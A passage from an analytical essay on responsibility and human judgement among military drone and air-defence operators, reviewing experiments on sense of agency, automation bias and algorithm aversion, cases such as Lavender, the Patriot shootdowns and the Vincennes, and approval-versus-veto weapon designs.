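PTSD is a poor measure of felt responsibility, since a medic can develop it without having hurt anyone. Moral injury, the distress that can follow when someone does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates her own moral beliefs, is a better measure, because an operator who feels guilty about a killing has evidently not lost her sense of responsibility for it. Reliable figures are scarce, and DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that lawmakers want the Pentagon to find out how common moral injury is among crews. In a model from the US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2026), watching combat from afar contributes to moral injury, while support from other people reduces it.

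Most of this research concerns crews who were safe while they worked. In *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) interviewed Ukrainian veterans. They warn that foreign findings may not apply to these veterans, because they were defending their own territory, with different drones and in different conditions. One 39-year-old veteran denied that flying was like a computer game: "It felt as though you no longer had legs, but wings." But he was describing how it felt to fly, and someone can feel very present above a battlefield without feeling guilty about what he does there.

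Nine leading Ukrainian pilots told reporters at a competition in May 2026 that they sleep well and see their hits as necessary defence, according to Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026). A pilot may sleep well because he feels nothing for the people he kills, or because he has thought about killing them and believes he was right. Pilots who could not bear the work are also unlikely to be at a competition for the best ones.

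### Measuring the sense of agency

A better way to find out whether people feel responsible is to measure the feeling more directly. Psychologists study the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. The simplest method is to ask people, but they may give the answer they think they ought to give.

Another method, intentional binding, avoids the question. A person presses a key, hears a tone within a second, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Psychologists therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The sign is indirect, since a 50-millisecond difference in perceived delay is very different from a feeling of guilt or pride.

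Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used both methods on people who were hurting each other. In a laboratory, 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent chose 60 times whether to give the victim a painful electric shock, earning €0.05 for each shock, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander chose and told the agent what to do, and both earned the money. The real delay between key press and tone averaged half a second.

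| Role | What she did | Average estimate of the delay | Stated responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chose freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent | Followed orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander | Gave the orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander | Watched the agent choose | 475 ms | – |

Following orders weakened the agents' sense of agency on both measures. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations) was 0.73 for the delay and 1.37 for stated responsibility. The commanders said they were responsible, but they judged the delay to be no shorter than when they had only watched. On this measure, the sense of agency that the agents lost did not pass to the commanders.

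An operator who fires on command is like the agent. One who authorises a strike that a separate weapon carries out is more like the commander, because she decides and something else acts. Caspar and colleagues suspected that their commanders felt less agency partly because they only spoke and never pressed a key. If so, moving the operator further from the trigger might also weaken her sense of agency, even if she still makes every decision. However, the go-between in this experiment was a person, not a machine.

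Orders may affect soldiers' sense of agency differently from civilians'. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), men gave shocks either freely or on an experimenter's orders. Orders weakened the sense of agency among 39 civilian students (effect size 0.61) but made no clear difference among 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, whether a uniformed officer or a civilian scientist gave them. In a second study, orders also made no clear difference among 27 privates, but they weakened the sense of agency among 30 senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training, about as much as among the civilians (effect size 0.60).

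The 2020 paper suggests that people who get used to obeying come to experience their free choices like orders, and that training officers to be accountable reverses this. The evidence for this is weak, although the idea is appealing to anyone who trains operators. The first-year cadets took part at the start of their training, when the army had hardly had time to change them. The researchers looked for personality differences that might explain the result but found no convincing ones. They compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and the senior cadets had far more education than the privates. They also scored each man's estimates against his own average, so a man with little sense of agency throughout could look the same as a man with a lot. The scores are better evidence that orders made little difference to new cadets and privates than that either group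 felt little agency.

### Cadets with an AI adviser

A decision-support system only gives advice. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino, a researcher at the same academy, and three colleagues tested how such advice affects people. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Some decisions were morally hard and others were not. The cadets made them in three blocks: one without help, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI.

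The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally hard trials. They also said they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. Yet the implicit measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in the hard trials.

These results are compatible because they compare different things. Stated responsibility was lower when cadets decided with an AI than when they decided alone, while implicit agency was higher for hard decisions than for easy ones. A cadet could feel more involved in a hard decision than in an easy one and still feel less responsible for it than if he had made it alone. Stated responsibility also fell with both AIs. If it fell only because cadets had an excuse for killing, we might expect the drop only with the aggressive AI, so having an adviser may be enough to cause it.

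A separate experiment by the same team indicates how large such a fall might be. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers made similar decisions with and without an AI, and had either 15 or 4 seconds for each. They then rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

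| Comparison | Average ratings | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, with AI | 75.2, 69.1 | 0.25 |
| 15 seconds, 4 seconds | 73.3, 70.8 | 0.18 |

These effects are large by the usual conventions, but in an experiment where each person serves as their own comparison, the effect size depends heavily on how consistently the ratings moved. Advice from the AI lowered the ratings by only about six points on a 200-point scale, or 3%, and participants still placed themselves well towards the "fully responsible" end. In the 2018 experiment, orders lowered ratings by 48 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison is rough because the scales and participants were different, but advice seems to weaken the feeling of responsibility far less than orders do.

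Even this small effect may not look the same in war. Nobody dies in a simulation. An operator who follows a system's advice for months might also come to feel much less responsible, or might become warier after its first bad mistake. The participants also saw the outcome of each decision before rating their responsibility for it, so their ratings may partly reflect how well it turned out.

The feeling does seem to respond to what the software does. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about cadets and officers in a similar task, included some advice that was obviously wrong. Participants again felt less responsible when they had an AI, but they seemed to readjust when it made a mistake. (Whether operators notice and reject bad advice is the subject of the next section.)

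### Does feeling less responsible make anyone less responsible?

A weaker sense of responsibility does not by itself make an operator less responsible. If it did, an operator who had grown used to killing and felt nothing would be less to blame than a colleague who agonised over every strike. The commanders in the 2018 experiment had no more implicit sense of agency when they ordered shocks than when they watched someone else choose, but they did choose, and they ordered more than thirty shocks each on average. People can also feel responsible when they are not to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander, but we do not blame him.

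Judgements about responsibility can even change with how an AI's role is worded. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which some people read that "Dr. AI advised" something and others read that someone had used an AI system to advise. The two groups assigned responsibility for the resulting harm differently, especially if they had little experience of such systems. The wording did not change who did what, so at least one group must have been misled.

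Sometimes, however, an operator feels less responsible because she does have less control. If software hides the video from her or leaves her four seconds to decide, she may be right to rate her own responsibility lower. But her excuse is that she could not see or had no time, and a colleague in the same seat who felt fully responsible would have the same excuse. Advice alone does not reduce her responsibility either, if Miller is right that responsibility is not a fixed total divided among people.

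Royakkers and van Est could reply that detachment is more than a feeling, because on their view the operator no longer grasps what she is doing and so fails the knowledge condition for blame. This is plausible if she sees only symbols on a map, but much less so if she sees a man carrying a child and no longer minds. She then has all the information she needs and lacks only concern, and an attributionist would say we should blame her for precisely that lack of concern.

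Detachment would also excuse an operator if it left her unable to respond to reasons. The participants in the experiment with time limits could still do so. They attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and they had an AI adviser for half of the experiment. Two years of real strikes might damage an operator's ability to respond to reasons more than an afternoon of simulated ones. If she ended up approving targets without looking, we might blame her less for a particular strike and put more blame on the officers who kept her in the job.

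The operator's view of herself does matter to her responsibility on one theory, Fischer and Ravizza's, which requires a person to see herself as the agent of what her deliberation produces. But someone who rates her responsibility at 69 instead of 75 still sees herself that way, and it is hard to imagine a drone crew that doesn't.

The feeling could still matter a lot if it affects how people behave. The evidence from the shock experiments is mixed. In the first, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60), which fits the idea that people do more harm when someone else carries it out. In the second, which had 33 new participants and had commanders press a key, participants chose fewer shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.3 against 36.3). The 2020 study could not show whether a strong sense of agency helps people refuse bad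 orders, because hardly anyone disobeyed.

Better evidence comes from civilians who let a machine act for them. Rahwan (2025) reports in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* that, across 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, participants behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to an AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in sharing out money gave less of it away. Those who normally cared more about others were especially likely to involve the AI, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. Cheating and stinginess differ from killing, but the results are more worrying for autonomous weapons, to which an operator can delegate the decision, than for systems that only advise her.

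Suppose an operator could approve each target herself, but switches the weapon to automatic because she does not want the deaths to feel like her doing. This may well make her feel less responsible, but she is still responsible for choosing automatic mode, much as an operator who skips a briefing is responsible for not knowing what it covered. If her commander knew that operators used automatic mode for this reason and kept it available, he shares the responsibility for what the weapon then does.

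## Do operators judge for themselves or defer to the machine?

Operators advised by software may tend to rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or to reject it even when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion). Critics of military AI mostly worry about automation bias, because an operator who approves whatever the software proposes has only nominal control. The evidence is mixed. In some experiments people gave up correct judgements when a machine contradicted them, while in others soldiers trusted software less than they trusted a colleague.

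To tell whether an operator trusts the machine too much, too little or neither, researchers need to know when it is wrong as well as how often she accepts its recommendations. Accepting 95 recommendations out of 100 may be sensible if 95 of them are right, and disastrous if only 60 are.

### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants random advice from a robot. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could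 kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its advice was random or whether their own answers were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
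| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that answered through a text box in 65.1%.

Participants had a reason to follow the robot. When two advisers who make independent mistakes disagree about a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. Participants in the second experiment thought the robot was more accurate than they were, rating its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They were wrong, but they had no feedback that could have shown them this.

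Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have noticed something was wrong, since the robot disagreed with them half the time. That would have been hard to notice in 12 rounds. Someone who is right 72% of the time will disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about 32% of rounds, or about four of the 12. By chance, they would disagree in six or more rounds about one time in six.

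But deciding who is more likely to be right is different from deciding whether to fire. Imagine that she remembers a civilian symbol, and an adviser that really is right 90% of the time reports an enemy. If enemies and civilians are equally common, the probability of an enemy is:

(0.28 × 0.9) / (0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.1) ≈ 78%

That is below the 83% needed to justify a strike if killing an innocent person is five times as bad as sparing an enemy. So she should change her mind about the symbol but still not fire. Participants leaned this way, in that they were less willing to reverse an identification or a decision about killing if they had first seen a civilian. An operator should treat disagreement with the machine as a reason to hold fire, rather than as a question of which of them is right.

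The experiment shows how people behave when they cannot check anything. The symbols had disappeared, so looking at the image longer would not have helped. Holbrook and colleagues say their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they recommend testing people with military or police experience.

### Cadets and aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then got advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university, drawn from an earlier survey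 in nine countries.

The study measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the rounds with an AI, and members of the public in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

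The cadets followed bad advice about half as often as the public, but the reason is unclear. The public answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues think this matters little, because recognising a wing shape takes no technical knowledge, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from those three extra years. The groups also differed in skill. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot separate the effect of military training from that of the survey year. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

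The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5% of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person hardly mattered to the cadets (6.5% against 6.1%). We would want an operator to behave roughly as the cadets did, provided that somebody has tested the system properly and tells her the truth about the results.

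The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of its correct suggestions, which is very unlikely given how good they were at the task.

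The scoring seems to explain this. Kahn and colleagues count someone as following advice only if she switched to it, so a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed apparently counts as having rejected the advice. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine, but this means that the study gives no usable measure of aversion. The scoring probably also understates automation bias, because someone who had already made the mistake that the AI recommended could not switch to it.

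### Soldiers who preferred human analysts

The strongest evidence for algorithm aversion comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used for real targeting, then tested how it affected decisions about strikes. They found strong evidence of it, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

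*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that this gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that one study has clear limitations.

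This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers are in awe of machines. It is weaker evidence that they judge well, because it compares one source of advice with another rather than with the correct answer. In a hypothetical study, participants might approve 70% of the strikes that human officers proposed and 60% of those that software proposed, when only half of each deserved approval. They would have trusted the software less than the officers but still trusted both too much. Greater caution about software is also not always aversion. A soldier has good reason to hesitate if nobody has told her how accurate a new system is and many civilians will die if it is wrong.

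Australian researchers found that cadets neither deferred to the machine nor distrusted it. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 film clips in which a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon, such as a rifle, or a harmless object, such as a camera, and decided in each case whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct label, some a wrong one, and some none. The labels resembled those that image-recognition software produces.

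The labels made no significant difference to the 54 cadets in the first round. The researchers suspected the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets, but the labels still made no significant difference. In one set of clips, cadets were more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger had a camera than when he had a rifle, so they sometimes shot at people with cameras. A correct label might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the cadets do not seem to have used it much.

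With so few people, only a fairly large effect would show up. In the blurred round, each set of clips produced only about 54 decisions with a wrong label. Even so, the result is a useful challenge to both optimists and pessimists about military AI. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre points out that both assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

Advice about what to value may affect operators differently from advice about what is on the screen. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. Their options ranged from losing all the soldiers (about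 6 million people) and no civilians to losing all the civilians (about 4 million) and no soldiers.

The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets changed their answer, 48.8% of those advised by the robot and 47.6% of those advised by the person. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

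The near-identical figures for robot and human do not establish that the two are equally influential, because with groups this small a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Still, the assistant told them nothing new about the situation. If half of these future officers will change how many civilians they would sacrifice at a colleague's or a robot's suggestion, many of them probably had no settled view to begin with. That makes it harder to treat the operator's own moral judgement as a fixed standard for checking the machine.

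### Lavender and the twenty-second check

According to Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (2024), +972 Magazine and the Israeli site Local Call published a report on Lavender in the first week of April 2024. A source in the report described checking each target for about 20 seconds. Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Georgetown Security Studies Review took the short checks as evidence that soldiers had become "rubber stampers" for the machine. Israel's armed forces replied that +972 had exaggerated the role of such tools.

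A December 2024 Washington Post investigation drew on interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must approve every recommendation. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target. The army said that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation to support their view that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. It supports them only in part, because the Washington Post also reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people with no confirmation at all. Another source said that at certain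 times the only check required was that the target was male, as +972's source had also said. He did not object to halving the work in wartime, but said, "then they sometimes cut all the work." Most likely, practice varied a great deal between units and over time, and twenty-second checks happened but were not the general rule.

Even if every officer had spent 20 seconds, that would not show automation bias, which occurs in an individual's judgement. If a commander decides that one look at a photograph is enough, the officer who looks once is following a policy, whether or not she trusts the software. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction about armed forces in general. They place the fault with senior officers when following procedure means trusting a system more than one should. Training the officer to resist automation bias would do little good if she had no time to use the training.

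According to former officials who spoke to the Post, reports to senior commanders did not mention whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so those commanders could not have shown either bias toward software or aversion to it. One of the officials doubted that even the person writing the report always knew. The soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* were warier of software because the researchers told them which recommendations came from it. An officer who does not know she is relying on a machine has a good excuse for trusting it, but the people who removed the information do not.

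Software can also determine how many lawful targets an army attacks, without anyone seeing that as a decision. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, from choice or because they could not find or reach them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems weaken this restraint by producing so many targets. A former Israeli chief of staff said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine found 100 a day. An analyst might check each of those carefully and correctly but never ask whether the army should attack that many. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and that a determined army might cause similar destruction without the software.

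### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The crews of air-defence systems have had to make such decisions in very little time, with missiles ready to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery hit a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

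A British board of inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about spotting false alarms. The board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In 2005 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise reported that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software.

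The Patriot crews relied on the machine more than was justified, which looks like automation bias. But as with Lavender, the institution had a large part in it, because the crews did what they had been trained to do. Waiting was also riskier for them than for a drone operator in Nevada, because if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, it would have been heading for their own radar. Most of the responsibility seems to lie with the people who prepared crews for a heavy missile attack and then sent them to a war in which the sky was full of their own side's aircraft.

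The *Vincennes* is a common example of the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. If so, this would be a case of algorithm aversion.

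The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only half of that. The ship's recorded data correctly showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight. Members of the crew wrongly reported that it was descending and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. It had measured the aircraft's height and picked up its signals, and the crew had to interpret that data themselves, so they did not overrule a judgment made by the machine.

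The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, expected an attack and saw one, much as the team in Kabul saw explosives in a computer bag. They misread the machine, but there is little sign that they distrusted it. A crew with complete faith in Aegis could have made the same mistake, so teaching operators to trust such systems more would have done little to prevent it.

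### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain the results, but the chance to check the advice seems to matter most.

| Study | Who took part | Could they check the advice? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people, not selected for military experience | Only against a brief memory | Mostly gave way when the robot disagreed |
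| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 young members of the public | Yes, in the easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Better when they got more detail | Trusted software less than human analysts |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Yes, though less easily in blurred clips | Showed no clear response to the labels |
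| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | There was no agreed right answer | About half moved towards the advice |

People deferred most in Holbrook's experiments, where they had the least information. Within those experiments, participants who kept their answers had also started out about 17 percentage points more confident than those who deferred. The blurred Australian clips count against the explanation that people defer more when they are less sure, since making the task harder should have made the labels more influential. But the object in the stranger's hand still affected the cadets' decisions in those clips, so they could evidently still see a good deal.

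The studies also measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their participants might have deferred just as often to a person. *Black Box Warfare* compared the two and found that soldiers preferred the person. People could still follow a machine too much and a human colleague even more. The two American cadet studies found almost no difference between human and machine advice. Perhaps much of what writers call automation bias is an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure.

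Feedback could lead an operator to trust the machine too much or too little. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator whose software is wrong about one target in a thousand may approve targets for weeks without seeing a mistake, and may stop checking for them. If she does notice one, she may overreact. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists several causes of distrust, including a tendency to forgive human errors more readily than errors by algorithms. In the Belgian experiments, cadets seemed to readjust when the AI's mistakes were obvious. In war, an operator may have no reason to readjust, because she may never learn that the man she killed was a civilian.

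High stakes do not have a consistent effect either. Shereshevsky cites research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings, and the Israeli soldiers were warier when more civilians could die. Yet Holbrook's participants followed a robot's random advice even after the researchers had warned them about killing children. Nobody could die in any of these experiments, and it is hard to say whether the risk of real deaths would make an operator check more carefully or be keener to let the machine decide.

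Time pressure probably matters less than whether the operator can use the available time to reach a better decision. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to think, but thinking gave them no new information. The Patriot crew had only a minute, but the system might have corrected itself if they had spent that minute waiting.

People may also behave better when they know that researchers are watching. A commenter on Schneier's (2026) blog post *AI for Military Support*, which reproduced the Israeli study's abstract, asked whether this could explain why soldiers in the experiment distrusted software while officers in Gaza reportedly approved its targets in 20 seconds. It might explain some of the difference, but the officers in Gaza also had commanders who wanted targets quickly, and the people in the experiment did not. A soldier who privately distrusts a system may still approve what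 it proposes if she would otherwise have to explain her refusals to a superior many times a day.

An operator who wrongly follows a machine cannot excuse herself by saying that everyone has automation bias, just as she could not excuse laziness by saying that most people tend to be lazy. As in the case of the plumber's van, whether she is excused depends on what else she could see and what her unit had told her about the software.

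All five experiments gave people advice and then asked for a decision. None tested someone supervising a weapon that attacks unless she stops it. Such a supervisor may go hours without being asked for a decision, and her typical mistake is to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Researchers call this an error of omission, and Kahn and colleagues say their experiment could not detect it. If pilots are bad at taking over suddenly after hours of watching a screen, as Elish argues, supervisors of weapons probably are too. An army should find out how often supervisors catch a weapon's mistakes before it relies on them in a war.

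## Which design choices change what the operator is responsible for?

Supervisors who miss a weapon's mistakes may be careless, or they may have a job that nobody could do well. Which is true often depends on choices that other people made earlier, such as how many weapons one person watches and what happens if she does nothing. Such choices change the operator's share of the blame by changing what she controls, what she knows or what she is free to refuse. If a choice reduces any of these, she has a better excuse, and the people who made the choice bear more of the responsibility. Researchers have tested only a few of these choices, and rarely in a task that involved firing.

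### Approval or veto

Under approval, software proposes an attack, which goes ahead only if the operator agrees. Under veto, the attack goes ahead unless she stops it. The outcome is much the same for targets she has checked, but targets she has not checked are attacked by default only under veto.

As an illustration, suppose an operator has a 60-second window and needs 20 seconds to review each engagement. She can check three.

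| | 5 engagements proposed | 50 engagements proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 3 (60%) | 3 (6%) |
| Unchecked, under approval | 2 do not happen | 47 do not happen |
| Unchecked, under veto | 2 go ahead | 47 go ahead |

Suppose an operator has one minute to review 50 planned engagements, which is enough time to check three. If the weapon needs her approval to fire, she can refuse by doing nothing, so lack of time is a poor excuse for a wrongful killing. If she approves all 50 without looking, that is her choice. If the weapon fires unless she vetoes it, we cannot blame her for failing to check the other 47, because nobody could have checked them in time. We might still ask why she checked those three rather than the ones nearest a village, or why she did not stop the whole attack if she had a button for that. Whoever gave her 50 engagements and one minute must answer for the engagements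 she had no time to check.

Holding fire is not always the safer default. If the 50 targets are attack drones heading for a city, approval lets 47 of them through. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security site, makes this argument for Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without anyone approving each interception. (Ukraine's defence ministry has said that the operators of its newer interceptors select the incoming aircraft, so practice may vary.)

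The earlier formula for an 87% score applies here too. Let *w* be how many times worse it is to hit a wrong target than to spare a right one. If one proposed engagement in ten is wrong, letting an unchecked one go ahead does less expected harm than blocking it only if *w* is below 9. *w* may be that low for interceptors chasing uncrewed drones over empty fields, but very unlikely for missiles aimed at vans in a town. The officer who switches a weapon to veto mode has in effect chosen a value of *w* for every target that nobody checks.

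### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
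| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects the target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. When people think quickly and automatically, they suppress doubt, invent explanations and tend to accept what a computer suggests. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a lorry may be certain that they are loading rifles. Slow deliberation can correct this, but it takes time and attention. At level 3, Sharkey thinks, people come to trust the computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4 they also have no time for doubt, and the attack goes ahead if they hesitate. He cites the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface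 Design* (Cummings, 2006) states that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, although the British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

Sharkey is right about ten-second vetoes, but his levels seem a poor guide to how much an operator decides. He admits that people may accept the top target on a ranked list, in which case level 2 works like level 3. An operator with two hours of video and one proposed target (level 3) can deliberate better than one with ten seconds and a list of six (level 2). Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) modify level 4 so that the person supervises the weapon and can override its choices and abort the attack. They don't mention a time limit, and some supervisors with that power would have plenty of time to think.

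Sharkey's levels are less useful than his conclusion that whoever starts an attack should know the situation in the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active part, have time to deliberate, and have a fast way to stop the attack. An operator who lacks one of these has some excuse for the mistakes that result. Full awareness of the target area is a demanding standard, though, and most officers who have ordered an artillery barrage did not meet it.

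### Four modes in one experiment

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues compared approval and veto directly, in a task with no firing. Their 41 participants, more than half of whom had no experience with drones, supervised four simulated drones looking for soldiers along several desert routes. They labelled each soldier as an enemy, a friend or neutral, and then chose a route without enemies for a convoy. Everyone flew one five-minute mission in each of four modes. In each mission the drones missed two targets and, in the modes where they supplied labels, mislabelled two more. The researchers had told participants that the drones were about 90% reliable.

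| Mode | What the drones did after finding a soldier | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Distress score | Wrong routes chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing more | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested a label | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Consent | Filled in a label, which the person had to confirm or change | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Veto | Filled in and confirmed a label, which the person could change | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

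The consent and veto modes did significantly better than the manual and advice modes on accuracy, workload and distress, and did not differ significantly from each other. There were too few wrong routes for us to conclude much from them. But the more the drones did, the more of their labelling mistakes people left uncorrected, and people left the most uncorrected in the veto mode.

A good overall score can therefore hide poor supervision. The drones found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 correctly, so if the score counts all 26, a participant under veto who did nothing would have scored about 85%. Participants in that mode added only three or four percentage points. This may not matter much when the task is drawing a map, because the total number of correct labels is what counts, but in an attack, the software's uncorrected mistakes can kill people who should have been spared.

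Veto also meant something milder in this experiment than it does for a weapon, because the drones acted first and the person could correct the label afterwards, which would be too late after a missile strike. Rebensky and colleagues favour consent for reconnaissance but suggest that advice, which makes the person enter the label herself, may suit missile strikes better. That seems sensible, but their experiment did not test it.

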